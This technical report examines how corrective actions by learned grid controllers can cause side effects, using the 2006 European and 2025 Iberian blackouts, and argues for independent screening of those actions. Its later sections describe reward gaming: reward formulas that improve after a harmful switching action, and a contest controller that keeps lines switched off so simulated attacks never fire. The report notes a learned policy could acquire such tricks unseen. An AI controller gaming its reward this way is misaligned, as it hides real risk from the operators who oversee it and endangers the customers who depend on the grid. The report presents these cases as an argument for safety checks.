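# Checking corrective actions by learned controllers for harmful side effects in critical infrastructure

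## Corrective actions, operating limits and learned controllers

Power grids, cooling plants and water networks have operating limits, such as a maximum current for each power line or a minimum pressure at each tap. When a system breaches a limit or is about to, an operator or automatic controller takes a corrective action to keep it within limits or bring it back, such as opening a circuit breaker or turning down a generator. Grid operators also call this a remedial action. The parts of these networks depend on one another physically, so fixing a problem in one place can cause another elsewhere, and engineers try to predict an action's consequences before carrying it out. They have a further reason to do so when a learned controller chooses the action, because nobody wrote down the rule it follows. A learned controller is a function, usually a neural network, that its developers have trained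 on data or in simulation to choose actions based on measurements.

A blackout on 8 September 2011 shows how a corrective action can have harmful side effects, although the controller in that case followed a fixed rule rather than a learned one. The rule protected a transformer at El Centro, in California's Imperial Valley, by automatically disconnecting generators in Mexico whenever more than 269 megawatts (MW) flowed towards El Centro over a connection called the S Line. That afternoon, ten minutes into a disturbance, it disconnected 432 MW of generation. Replacement power came in over Path 44, a group of five lines running south towards San Diego, and the current there rose from about 8,400 amperes to about 9,500. Path 44 had its own protection scheme, which cut San Diego off from the north if the current stayed above 8,000 amperes. That scheme acted 23 seconds later, and about 2.7 million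 customers in the region lost power.

FERC, the US energy regulator, and NERC, the body that writes North America's reliability standards, later simulated the alternatives (FERC and NERC, 2012). The current on Path 44 was over 8,000 amperes before the El Centro scheme acted, and it would have stayed there if the scheme had done nothing. But if the scheme had opened the S Line and left the generators running, the current would have settled at about 7,730 amperes and San Diego would probably have kept its power. The Imperial Valley would have lost power either way. A calculation could have identified this better action beforehand, but nobody had made one.

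The extra current on Path 44 was a side effect, also called a secondary violation. A side effect is a limit violation that a corrective action causes or worsens somewhere other than at the problem it is meant to fix. Human operators' corrective actions also had side effects in the European disturbances of 2006 and 2025. A screen is a procedure that predicts the consequences of a proposed action and accepts or rejects it before anyone carries it out.

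### Why effects spread

Electric power divides over every path between where it enters the network and where it leaves, with more flowing on paths with lower impedance. A change to one path changes the flow on all the others almost at once. Operators therefore cannot send electricity from a chosen generator to a chosen customer.

A corrective action can remove one overload and cause others. A line's loading is the flow on it divided by its limit, and the line is overloaded when its loading is above 1, or 100%. Suppose three electrically identical lines run in parallel and share 300 MW, 100 MW each. One is old and has a limit of 90 MW, so its loading is 1.11. The other two have limits of 140 MW and loadings of 0.71. If a controller disconnects the old line, its overload is gone, but the other two now carry 150 MW each and are overloaded, with loadings of 1.07.

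Real grids are meshes of thousands of lines, and the line that is harmed may be far away or belong to another company. The 2011 disturbance began when a single 500-kilovolt line in Arizona went out of service. Its power moved to lower-voltage networks further north and overloaded three transformers there. FERC and NERC found that most of the neighbouring operators had left these transformers out of their next-day studies. Han, Xu and Hill (2026), in *Power Grid Topology Control*, argue that switching has a wider reach than adjustments to generation or demand, whose effects are more local. The disconnected generators in Mexico show that these more local effects can still cover a large territory.

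Pipe networks behave similarly. Water takes every open route between two points, and the pressure at each junction depends on the flow in all the pipes around it. A valve that closes to protect one pipe diverts water into neighbouring pipes and can leave a downstream district short of supply. A cooling unit that opens its valve wide lowers the pressure available to the other units on the same loop. The main difference is that tanks and the thermal mass of a building store a surplus or cover a shortage for minutes or hours, whereas a grid has to balance supply and demand continuously.

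### The limits, and how long they can be exceeded

A grid action can cause problems other than overloads. In *Transmission Topology Optimization Using Accelerated MapElites*, Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut (2026), from the Belgian-German grid company Elia Group and a German research centre, list current, voltage, short-circuit and dynamic stability among the checks a switching proposal should pass. They also discard any proposal that would cut off part of the network.

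| Limit | What a breach means | How long a breach can last |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal | Too much current in a line or transformer, which overheats; a hot line sags towards the ground | Often minutes for a small overload; seconds where it is large or the protection is tight |
| Voltage | Voltage at some point in the network above or below its permitted range | Minutes for a small excursion; far less for a large one, because generators and other equipment disconnect themselves |
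| Short-circuit current | A fault would drive more current than the breakers can interrupt | No safe duration: the breach stays hidden until a fault occurs, and then the breaker has a fraction of a second |
| Stability | Generators fall out of step, or frequency or voltage does not settle after a disturbance | From under a second to a few minutes |
| Islanding | Part of the network loses its connection to the rest | No grace period: an island without enough generation of its own fails within seconds |

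Only the thermal limit has much flexibility. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), the operating rulebook for Europe's transmission grids, defines "transitory admissible overloads" as temporary overloads that do no physical damage as long as they stay within a defined size and duration.

However, the equipment's actual tolerance may differ from its official one. In 2011 the operators in California saw that Path 44 was above its official rating of 2,500 MW and believed they had 30 minutes to bring it down. But the automatic separation scheme had a threshold of about 3,100 MW, and it acted 26 seconds after the current crossed it. No one in any control room was monitoring that threshold. The utility that owned the first transformers to fail had set their relays to disconnect them at 127% of normal rating, not far above their emergency rating of 110%, which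 left its staff almost no time to react. A screen that used the official limits without the relay settings would have repeated the operators' mistake.

### One failure ahead

Grid operators also have to plan for possible equipment failures. They write N-0 for the grid with no unexpected outage and N-1 for the grid after the loss of one element, such as a line, transformer or generator. The N-1 criterion requires that the loss of any single element not cause further limit violations or a cascade, in which overloaded lines disconnect one after another and shift their load onto the remaining lines.

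Under the European Commission's regulation, each operator must simulate a list of such failures at least once every 15 minutes. A grid is in the "normal state" if it is within its limits now and would remain so after any failure on the list. It is in the "alert state" if it is within its limits now but some listed failure would cause a breach that no available remedial action could correct. It is in the "emergency state" if it has already breached a limit. A corrective action can therefore move a grid from the emergency state only to the alert state, yet look completely successful on the overload display.

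The definition of "normal" takes into account the remedial actions that operators could use after a failure. A grid may run in a state where losing line A would overload line B, as long as an action to relieve B is ready. If that action has a side effect nobody has noticed, the grid was not N-1 secure even before the failure.

### What operators can change, and how they predict the result

A topology action changes how grid elements are connected. The simplest opens or closes a line. A less obvious one takes place inside a substation, where lines, generators and loads attach to thick conductors called busbars. Operators can split one electrical junction into two by separating the busbars, or join two into one. Either change redistributes the power flows. Redispatch lowers output at some generators and raises it at others without changing the connections.

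Switching costs almost nothing because the breakers are already there. Redispatch means paying power stations to depart from their schedules, which is expensive in Germany, where much of the wind power is in the north and much of the demand is in the south and west. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Congestion management in Q4 2025 and the full year 2025* (2026) reports that congestion cost €2.95 billion in 2024 and, provisionally, €3.07 billion in 2025. The four German transmission operators expect it to cost €4.58 billion in 2027 and €4.87 billion a year from 2029 to 2031, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prognose des Umfangs und der Kosten der Maßnahmen für Engpassmanagement* (2026), though they base the forecast on studies of worst-case conditions. Better switching could save only part of these costs, because about €950 million of the 2025 total went on keeping reserve plants available and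 on similar costs that do not depend on how often the plants run.

To predict what an action will do, engineers run a power-flow calculation. The full version, AC power flow, solves nonlinear equations for the voltage at every point and the flow on every line. DC power flow is a fast linear approximation that, despite its name, still models an alternating-current grid. It ignores losses and treats all voltages as nominal, so it can reveal many overloads but no voltage problems.

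### Why anyone wants a learned controller

Learned controllers are attractive because a grid can be switched in so many ways. A substation with two busbars and n elements (lines, generators and loads) can be arranged in up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways, which is 512 for ten elements and over half a million for twenty. The French operator RTE can act on more than 30,000 breakers. In *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025) count about 65,000 possible actions at each step on a test grid of only 36 substations, so there are more than four billion ways to take two in a row. Human planners have time to check only a few options. According to Westerbeck and colleagues, planners in Germany have about 45 minutes to find a good topology by hand, and those in Belgium aim for less than 30.

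Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train a controller for this. At each step the controller receives the state (line flows, generation, demand, switch positions), chooses an action, and receives a number called the reward, which might be higher when lines have more spare capacity. The controller's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training takes a great many trials, and most of the early ones go badly, so the controller practises on a simulator instead of a real grid. RTE publishes one, Grid2Op, and since 2019 has used simulated grids to run competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. A trained controller can propose an action in a fraction of a second.

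It is less clear that learning is necessary. Van der Sar and colleagues report that a learned agent won the 2022 competition, but the second-placed entry was a brute-force search through 314 preselected topology actions, and the third-placed entry also used no learning. The Elia team's method is also a search, which tests tens of thousands of topologies per second on graphics processors. Whether learning is necessary matters little for screening, because an action's side effects depend on the same physics however the action was chosen.

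### The 2017 proposal

The idea of checking a learned controller's proposals in a physical simulator before they reach the control room goes back at least to Donnot, Guyon and colleagues (2017), in *Introducing machine learning for power system operation support*, a collaboration between RTE and French academic researchers. Inspired by AlphaGo, which learned to play Go partly by imitating human experts, they proposed to imitate RTE's dispatchers, the engineers who run the grid. They also recognized that mistakes matter more on a grid than in Go, since an action may fix one problem while triggering others. They therefore wanted to test every action in the simulators that dispatchers already used before any dispatcher saw it.

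The researchers had about 485,000 snapshots of the French grid, taken every five minutes from late 2011 to August 2016, but no record of why operators had changed any given switch. Many of the changes were for maintenance. To find the protective ones, the researchers combined the switch positions from one moment with the generation and demand from a later one, and simulated the result. If a line overloaded in the simulation, a switching action between the two moments might have prevented that overload on the real grid. They then tested the recorded switching actions one at a time to see which removed the overload. Six months of data from 2012 yielded 1.16 million of these hypothetical grids. About 81,000 were insecure, and a single action was enough to fix about 17,600 of those.

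As written, their procedure keeps an action if it removes the violation under study, even if it causes a new one. A controller that learned from these examples could learn some harmful actions along with the good ones, so the simulator test at the end is important.

In the proposed workflow, one neural network would estimate power flows quickly and another, trained to imitate dispatchers, would suggest which substation to act on. The software would use the fast estimates to search for a promising action at that substation. Accurate models, including models of the grid's behaviour in the seconds after switching, would then confirm that the action solved the problem and caused none elsewhere. If the software found nothing, the choice would stay with the dispatcher. Most of this was still a plan. The team had tested the flow-estimating network on standard grids of 30 and 118 nodes, with typical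 errors of 1 to 2%, but had not yet trained the second network.

### Three questions about one action

Donnot and colleagues treat an action as acceptable if S(g ⊙ a) is empty, where g is the grid, a is the proposed action, g ⊙ a is the grid once the action has taken effect, and S is a function that returns a list of security violations. The difficulty is deciding what S should cover, which depends on three questions.

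If the grid model is accurate, a single AC power flow on the altered grid shows whether the action immediately breaches a thermal or voltage limit. Short-circuit and stability limits need separate calculations.

Checking whether a corrective action would lead to a breach after one more failure requires repeating the calculation with each element removed in turn. Donnot and colleagues estimated that this would multiply their computing by 10,000, so they used a cruder rule, that every line stay below 95% of its thermal limit with nothing removed (N-0). The standard competition rules that van der Sar and colleagues describe are also N-0 rules, although some of the contests added an opponent that attacks lines.

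A corrective action that satisfies every limit now can still lead to a breach later, because demand may rise, the wind may drop, and equipment that has just operated may be unavailable for a while. In Grid2Op, for example, the controller must wait before switching the same line or substation again. An action at noon can satisfy every limit, even with any one line out of service, and still leave the controller with no way to keep all lines below 100% of their limits during the evening peak at six o'clock.

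## Corrective actions with side effects: the European grid in 2006 and 2025

Human operators chose the corrective actions in the European grid disturbances of 4 November 2006 and 28 April 2025, but both cases show what a screen of a learned controller's actions must catch. In 2006, dispatchers skipped a calculation that would have revealed their mistake. In 2025, the operators' actions fixed the problem they were meant to fix and left voltages within their limits, but the blackout began about ten minutes later.

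### 4 November 2006: joining two busbars

The 2006 disturbance began with a request to switch off a power line for a passing ship, according to *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* by UCTE, then the association of continental Europe's grid operators. A shipyard wanted to take the cruise ship *Norwegian Pearl* down the River Ems to the North Sea, and it asked the German operator E.ON Netz to switch off a double 380-kilovolt (kV) line between Conneforde and Diele while the ship passed. E.ON Netz had done this several times before. Two neighbouring operators, RWE in Germany and TenneT in the Netherlands, checked the plan for 1 a.m. on 5 November. The shipyard then asked to move the time to 10 p.m. on 4 November. E.ON Netz told its neighbours about the change only at 7 p.m. that day, too late for them to reduce cross-border trade as they had for the original time.

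E.ON Netz's staff judged from experience, without calculating it, that the grid would still meet the N-1 criterion with the line out. They opened the two circuits at 21:38 and 21:39. More than 600 MW moved onto the line from Landesbergen to Wehrendorf, which connects E.ON Netz's grid to RWE's. UCTE's investigators later simulated the grid as it was at that moment and found that it was not N-1 secure, because losing either of two other lines would have immediately disconnected the Landesbergen–Wehrendorf line. RWE had run an N-1 analysis before and after the switching and found its own grid secure, but had not simulated any failures inside E.ON Netz's grid.

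The two companies also used different limits for the line they shared. A protective relay at each end would automatically disconnect the line at a current that the company at that end had chosen.

| Current on the Landesbergen–Wehrendorf line | E.ON Netz (Landesbergen end) | RWE (Wehrendorf end) |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal capacity | 2,000 A | 2,000 A |
| Warning | 1,000 A and 2,000 A | 1,795 A |
| Highest accepted current | 2,550 A, for up to an hour | 1,995 A |
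| Relay trips the line | 3,000 A | 2,100 A |

Only the lower tripping current mattered, since a line is out of service as soon as either end opens. E.ON Netz said its dispatchers did not know about the 2,100 A setting. RWE said it had supplied the figure, most recently in 2003, and according to UCTE, RWE mentioned the settings again in one of three telephone calls between 21:46 and 21:52 that evening. Either way, the dispatchers made their decision without using the figure.

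Shortly after 22:05 the current passed RWE's warning level, and at 22:08 RWE called to ask for urgent action. E.ON Netz's dispatchers decided to join the two separated busbars at the Landesbergen substation, which they expected to reduce the current on the line to Wehrendorf by about 80 A. Because they were in a hurry, they did not run a power-flow calculation or consult RWE. They joined the busbars at 22:10:11. UCTE's simulation shows that this raised the current by 67 A. At 22:10:13 the relay at Wehrendorf tripped the line.

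Their mistake about the direction is understandable. Joining two busbars lets power that arrives on one leave through the lines on the other. Whether this increases or reduces the flow on a particular line depends on the substation's layout and on the impedances and flows in the surrounding network. In the simulation, the flow to Wehrendorf rose from 1,225 MW to 1,274 MW, and nobody can reliably judge by eye whether a 4% change will be an increase or a decrease.

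Other lines then overloaded and tripped, and 15 seconds later the European grid had split into three. The western part lost about 8,900 MW of imports, and its frequency fell from 50 hertz (Hz) to about 49 Hz in eight seconds. Automatic equipment disconnected customers to stop the fall. These disconnections and some manual cuts by operators shed about 17,000 MW of load, nearly twice the missing imports, because about 10,900 MW of generation in the west also tripped. More than 15 million households lost power. The operators rejoined the three parts within 38 minutes and restored normal supply in under two hours.

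### What a screen would have caught in 2006

A single power-flow calculation would have shown that the action would increase the current on the line it was supposed to relieve. If the calculation had included RWE's limits, it would also have shown that the line was already above its warning level and moving towards a trip. Either result would have been a good reason for a screen to reject the action.

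However, a screen that only compared currents with limits could have accepted the action if it used E.ON Netz's limits. E.ON Netz was willing to tolerate 2,550 A on the line for an hour, but the line tripped at about 2,100 A. A second test, whether the action reduces the problem at all, would have rejected it despite the incorrect limit.

Rejecting the busbar action might not have saved the grid. UCTE concluded that the decision "cannot be considered as a cause of the disturbance", because the grid was insecure before it. The flow had risen by about 130 MW in the preceding eight minutes and might have tripped the line anyway. The dispatchers also had few alternatives. Redispatch took at least 15 minutes to arrange, and German law and company procedures required them to try switching first. UCTE's verdict seems fair, though the line held until the dispatchers joined the busbars. E.ON Netz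 had omitted a more valuable check half an hour earlier, before it opened the Conneforde–Diele line, when it could still have postponed the ship. UCTE recommended that operators run N-1 simulations regularly and test the effect of their remedial actions numerically.

### 28 April 2025: damping the oscillations

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power, leaving more than 50 million people without electricity, some for as long as 16 hours. ENTSO-E, the successor to UCTE, convened a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The panel's report, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), describes the blackout as the first of its kind in Europe, because the immediate problem was excessive voltage.

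That problem was power oscillations, in which voltage, frequency and power flows swing around their normal values. The first lasted from 12:03 to 12:08, with a swing roughly every 1.6 seconds, and mainly affected Spain and Portugal. The panel traced it to unstable power-electronic converters, the devices that connect solar plants and similar sources to the grid, in one area of southern Spain. In the second, from 12:19 to 12:22, generators in Iberia swung against generators in eastern Europe about once every five seconds. Maio, in *Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*, notes that the damping became negative around 12:19. Each swing was then larger than the one before, so operators could not simply wait for the oscillation to die out.

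The Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica, and the French operator, RTE, had an agreed protocol for such events. They reconnected lines in Spain, which strengthened the connection between distant generators. They cut exports to France (by 800 MW during the first oscillation and 500 MW during the second, according to Maio) because long-distance flows make such oscillations worse. They switched a direct-current link between the two countries to a fixed power level, a measure that Red Eléctrica (2025) called highly effective in past events. Voltage dipped during the oscillations, so the Spanish operators also disconnected some shunt reactors, which are large coils that hold voltage down.

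The oscillations died away. But the reconnected lines, the export cuts and the disconnected reactors all pushed voltage up.

### Why lightly loaded lines raise voltage

An alternating-current grid carries reactive power as well as the power that does useful work. Reactive power moves back and forth between the electric and magnetic fields of the grid's equipment. A local surplus of it raises the voltage, and a local shortage lowers it.

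A transmission line both produces and absorbs reactive power. Its conductors act as a capacitor, which produces an amount that depends on the voltage. The current creates a magnetic field, which absorbs an amount that depends on the current. The line's net production is roughly

Q = BV² − 3XI²

where V is the voltage, I is the current, and B and X are fixed properties of the line. The voltage hardly changes from hour to hour, so the first term is nearly constant. The second shrinks quickly as the current falls. A heavily loaded line therefore absorbs reactive power overall, and a lightly loaded one produces it.

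Suppose that one line produces 60 units of reactive power and absorbs 80, so it takes 20 units from the grid. Operators then reconnect an identical line beside it, and the current divides equally between the two. Because each line carries half the original current, it absorbs a quarter as much, 20 units, while still producing 60. The pair now supplies 80 units to the grid, which raises the voltage even though nothing has changed at any power station or customer.

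The Imperial College engineer Bialek, in *Iberian blackout*, counts ten 400 kV lines that operators reconnected in this way. Many of the lines that operators reconnected that morning were ones they had earlier switched off to keep voltage down. The US research institute EPRI, in its *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), describes switching lines off for this purpose as a common practice in Spain.

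Cutting exports raised voltage in two ways. It lowered the current on lines across Spain, and it reduced the reactive power that renewable plants in the south absorbed. Exports were cut by turning down these plants, and Spanish rules had them absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of voltage.

### From high voltage to blackout

By 12:32 the oscillations had subsided and voltages on the 400 kV grid were below 420 kV, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the panel's final report. Spain allowed up to 435 kV. Then voltages began to climb at many points at once.

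| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW, and small wind and solar units by another 208 MW; net demand on local networks rises by about 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, with the loss of 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several regions disconnect, 928 MW |
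| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, the direct-current line to France, disconnects |

Each plant that tripped stopped absorbing reactive power, and the loss of its output reduced the load on the lines. Both effects raised the voltage further, which tripped more plants. The loss of generation also lowered the frequency, and automatic equipment began to disconnect customers, as it had in 2006. Bialek explains that this time the disconnections probably made the overvoltage worse, because customers' equipment also absorbs reactive power and their demand had kept the lines loaded.

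The shunt reactors could have absorbed much of the surplus. Operators had been reconnecting them, and ENTSO-E found that this helped steady the voltage until 12:32, when about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected. To connect the rest, staff had to notice the voltage rising, choose a reactor and switch it on by hand. The first large trip came 57 seconds after the rise began. According to EPRI, the French operator has automatic switching on about half of its comparable equipment.

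The highest voltage that Spain permitted was also very close to the voltage at which plants could disconnect. The rules required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, and some plants had set their relays lower still. EPRI thinks the first trips happened while the 400 kV side of the grid was still within its limit. The transformers that connect plants to the grid correct their output voltage by changing a tap, but they typically wait 10 to 60 seconds before the first change. A fast rise on the 400 kV side can therefore reach the 220 kV side uncorrected and trip the equipment there.

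### How much the operators' measures mattered

None of the parties seems to deny that the measures raised the voltage, but they disagree about how much this contributed to the blackout. Several of them have a stake in the answer.

ENTSO-E's panel treats the measures as one of many factors. The others include renewable plants that did not respond to voltage, conventional generators that gave less voltage support than the rules required, manual reactors and badly set relays. The panel describes the voltage increase as a natural result of successful damping and says the voltage was still within the operational range. ENTSO-E is an association of grid operators. Its *28 April 2025 Blackout* page lists an expert from Red Eléctrica and three from Spain's regulator among the panel's members, although experts from the unaffected Austrian and Hungarian operators led the work.

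EPRI is more critical of the control room. It counts more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning. In one ten-minute period, operators disconnected 17 reactors, reconnected five lines and twice changed the voltage setting of a direct-current link. EPRI asks why they did not start hydroelectric plants, which can damp oscillations and control voltage at the same time. Iberdrola and Endesa, which run power plants in Spain, sponsored EPRI's review. EPRI wrote it from the panel's factual report of October 2025, before the final report came out.

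EPRI's estimate that damping was close to zero during the oscillations is weak evidence for its view that the mitigation was relatively ineffective. Damping measured during an oscillation is a poor guide to how well the measures worked afterwards, and both midday oscillations did stop. EPRI's observation that oscillations kept returning through the morning is stronger evidence, because it shows that the earlier measures had not removed the cause.

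A Spanish government committee also found that the measures contributed to the rise in voltage, Balkan Green Energy News reported. The Spanish state controls 20% of Red Eléctrica. Bialek makes the strongest claim, that overlooked interactions between oscillations and voltage control were a direct cause, alongside Spain's inadequate arrangements for controlling voltage. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, calls the effect of the predefined actions "one of the complications". In April 2026 the Spanish regulator opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica and several power companies.

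The panel's more modest view fits the sequence of events best. The measures left the voltage below 420 kV, and the collapse also required a rapid drop in renewable output on a grid with little fast voltage control. But the measures had used up some of the margin the grid needed to withstand such a drop.

### An omitted check and a check that looks too briefly

A power-flow calculation with the correct limits would have shown that the busbar action in 2006 was harmful. The measures against the oscillations in 2025 would have passed the same check, because an AC power flow for the grid just after those measures would have shown voltages inside the permitted range.

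A useful screen in 2025 would have had to predict further ahead, estimating how far voltage could rise if solar output fell quickly and how much reactive power the operators could still absorb within a minute or so. Later methods formalise this as a question about safe sets. On 22 April, six days before the blackout, voltage in south-western Spain had risen by about 20 kV in under two minutes without any fault on the grid. A rise of that size and speed from just under 420 kV would take the grid past 435 kV, where plants could start to disconnect, before operators could switch many reactors by hand.

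The control room's existing tools may not have been able to give this warning. EPRI points out that the public reports do not say which tools Red Eléctrica had or whether they predicted the voltage rise. Programs that test for possible failures typically run every five to fifteen minutes, so when operators make two dozen changes in ten minutes, the results can be out of date before they appear. A simulation would also have needed to represent rooftop solar that operators could not see and small plants that disconnected for reasons the expert panel never established. Estimating the remaining reactive reserve would have been easier, since it does not require predicting which plant trips first. The panel's simulations indicate that a larger reserve could have prevented the cascade.

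## Why maximising reward does not rule out side effects

The operators of 2006 and 2025 had little practice with the emergencies they faced, whereas a learned controller can practise on thousands of simulated ones. Every simulated blackout lowers its reward, so it learns to avoid many harmful side effects. But maximising reward is a different mathematical problem from staying within limits, so training cannot rule out these side effects, and the controller's actions still need a separate check.

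Reinforcement learning looks for the policy that solves

maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where E stands for the average over everything that chance might do. A grid operator's problem is closer to

maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to gᵢ(sₜ) ≤ 0 for every limit i and every step t

where sₜ is the state of the grid at step t and gᵢ(sₜ) is the amount by which that state exceeds limit i. For a power line, g is the loading minus 1. In the first problem a breach is one cost among others, and enough reward elsewhere can outweigh it. In the second, no amount of reward can. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) states the consequence bluntly: standard algorithms offer no hard guarantee against catastrophic actions, especially under rare disturbances.

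### Putting a price on a blackout

Even with a large penalty for blackouts in its reward, a controller may risk causing one. Suppose a switching action saves €20,000 in redispatch costs and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a blackout, for which the designers have set a penalty of €100 million. The expected penalty is €10,000, so the action has an expected net gain of €10,000 and a policy that maximises expected reward will take it. If such opportunities arise 100 times a day, the policy will black out the grid about once every 100 days.

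Over those 100 days the policy saves €200 million and incurs one penalty of €100 million, so its choice is correct under the reward it was given. The penalty is too low. For a blackout like the Iberian one, which affected more than 50 million people, €100 million is less than €2 per person.

A larger penalty for blackouts helps, but it doesn't set a fixed limit on risk, because the policy still takes the action whenever the chance of a blackout is below the saving divided by the penalty. At a penalty of €10 billion, that threshold is 2 in a million, and a policy that took 100 actions a day at the threshold would cause a blackout about every 14 years. Some grid operators might accept that. But the policy would have to estimate the probability that precisely, and training is a poor way to learn it. In one set of experiments, van der Sar and colleagues trained agents for 100,000 decisions with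 133 substation actions to choose from. That is about 750 trials of each action if they are spread evenly. If one of the actions had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a blackout, there would be a 93% chance that it never caused one in training.

Discounting weakens the penalty further when the harm comes late. With γ = 0.99, the value used in those experiments, and five-minute steps, the noon action that makes a blackout unavoidable at the evening peak six hours later incurs only 49% of the blackout's nominal penalty.

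### Rewards that rise when a second line overloads

Designers rarely rely on a blackout penalty alone, because blackouts are too rare for the controller to learn much from it. They usually add a reward at every step for keeping lines lightly loaded. How they combine the lines' loadings into that reward matters a great deal, as the example of three parallel lines at the start of the report shows. Disconnecting the old line removed its overload (1.11) but raised the loading on each of the other two from 0.71 to 1.07, overloading both.

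The table applies four published reward formulas to that action. The first, a default in Grid2Op, adds up 1 − (1 − M)² over all lines, where M is a line's spare capacity as a share of its limit, or zero if it has none. The second is 2 − ρ when ρ, the highest loading on the grid, is below 0.95, and 2 − 2ρ otherwise. The third falls exponentially with the total overload and with the number of disconnected lines. The fourth is 1 as long as the grid keeps running.

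| Reward for one step | Before | After disconnecting the old line |
|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity, summed over lines | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Highest loading | −0.22 | −0.14 |
| Total overload and lines out | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Survival | 1 | 1 |

Two of the four go up. The first rises because a disconnected line carries nothing, so it counts as having all its capacity spare, while a line loaded to 107% of its capacity scores zero, the same as one at 150%. The second rises because the worst loading has fallen slightly and the formula does not include the number of overloaded lines.

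Training adds up rewards over many steps, so a controller can still learn that this action ends badly once the two overloaded lines trip. But it learns this from the collapse in the simulator. If a side effect doesn't lead to a simulated collapse, the total reward won't reflect the harm.

### What a game provides and a grid does not

Reinforcement learning earned much of its reputation in games such as Go, which suit it unusually well. The rules are exact, so a program can practise against itself under the same conditions as a real game. It can start again after every loss, and a loss harms nobody. The score also captures the whole goal, which is to win.

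A grid controller needs to practise in a simulator, where it can restart after a failure and blackouts do no harm. Dwivedi, Tajer and colleagues (2024) explain in *RL for Mitigating Cascading Failures* that random switching, the usual way for a learner to explore, quickly causes severe overloads and blackouts. Even in simulation, each early blackout ends the practice run, so the learner sees little of what would have come later.

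However, the simulator only approximates the grid. Investigators of the Iberian blackout never established why some small plants disconnected, so nobody could have programmed that behaviour into a simulator beforehand. People also have to design the score that the controller is trained to maximise.

### The contests and what they leave out

The Learning to Run a Power Network contests show how hard it is to design a good reward. Their simulator, Grid2Op, calculates an AC power flow for every five-minute step. An episode often covers about a month of simulated operation, but it ends early if a load or generator is disconnected from the grid or if the power-flow equations have no solution. An overload alone does not end the episode. A line can typically stay above 100% of its limit for two steps before it trips, though a very large overload trips it at once. If losing the line causes neither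 of those failures, the episode continues without it.

In the first contest, in 2019, entrants could only switch lines and rearrange substations. The score was a sum over all lines, according to *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019). Later contests used a scale from −100, for an immediate blackout, to 100. Doing nothing earned 0, completing every episode earned 80, and the remaining 20 points were for reducing energy losses and operating costs. The 2026 contest gives a fifth of the weight to using the available renewable energy.

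The contests leave out several limits that real operators watch. Van der Sar and colleagues note that the simulator handles voltage and the balance of generation and demand automatically, so a controller cannot fail by neglecting them. Its five-minute steps are also too long to represent an oscillation with a period of 1.6 seconds. A controller trained in these contests therefore could not have learned the lesson of April 2025. The rules on overloads are also lenient. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built on Grid2Op with several grid operators, notes that real operators try to prevent overheating at all costs.

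Some contests include an opponent that attacks lines. This is a rough substitute for the N-1 criterion, and it can change the results drastically. Van der Sar and colleagues trained an agent on a grid of 14 substations using PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the most common learning algorithm in this field. The agent survived 87.31% of the steps without the opponent and 4.69% with it. After training against the opponent, the agent survived 57.89% of the steps without it and only 5.74% with it.

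These numbers probably exaggerate the weakness. A simple search that simulated every action also survived only 9.03% of the steps under attack, no agent completed an episode, and other researchers have found that the grid is almost inoperable without some of its lines. Van der Sar and colleagues suggest repeating the tests with a more balanced opponent. Still, the 87% figure did not indicate how the agent would cope with an outage.

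A controller can also exploit the rules that govern an opponent's attacks. In the 2026 contest, each region of the grid has a set of lines open to attack, and an attack comes due every 32 hours on average. The simulator carries it out only if every line in that set is in service. In *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026) therefore had their controller block new attacks by keeping one such line per region switched off while the grid was lightly loaded. They picked the lines whose absence burdened the others least.

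This would make no sense on a real grid, where a storm can strike whether or not a line is already out. Krame Kadurha and colleagues acknowledge that the trick depends on the contest's rule. Their controller, which completed 189 of 208 test scenarios, has no learned decision rule, so the exploit was designed and documented by people. A learned controller could acquire the same behaviour from the reward alone, and its developers might see only a better score.

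### Survival as a measure of security

The best recent result on the 14-substation grid shows how well training for survival can work, and how hard its success is to interpret. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) adapted AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo. Whenever a line passes 98% of its limit, their program simulates an action, continues to the next critical moment and tries another action there, building a tree of possible futures with up to 250 simulations per decision. It then favours the branch that keeps the grid running longest, and a neural network learns from these choices.

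The best version survived 98.43% of a 28-day scenario on average, compared with 91.80% for the best PPO agent and 10.5% for doing nothing. The first two figures average the peak result from each of four training runs, so they somewhat overstate how well both methods perform.

That version used the simplest reward, 1 for each step survived and 0 for a collapse or an illegal action. Survival was 92.83% with the original AlphaZero grid reward, which depends on overloads and disconnected lines, and about 56% with a composite of operating cost, overloads, spare capacity and distance from the normal topology. Zetto and colleagues think the richer rewards gave the search conflicting goals. The effect may be specific to tree search, because van der Sar and colleagues found that the choice of reward made little difference to a PPO agent's survival on a grid of the same size.

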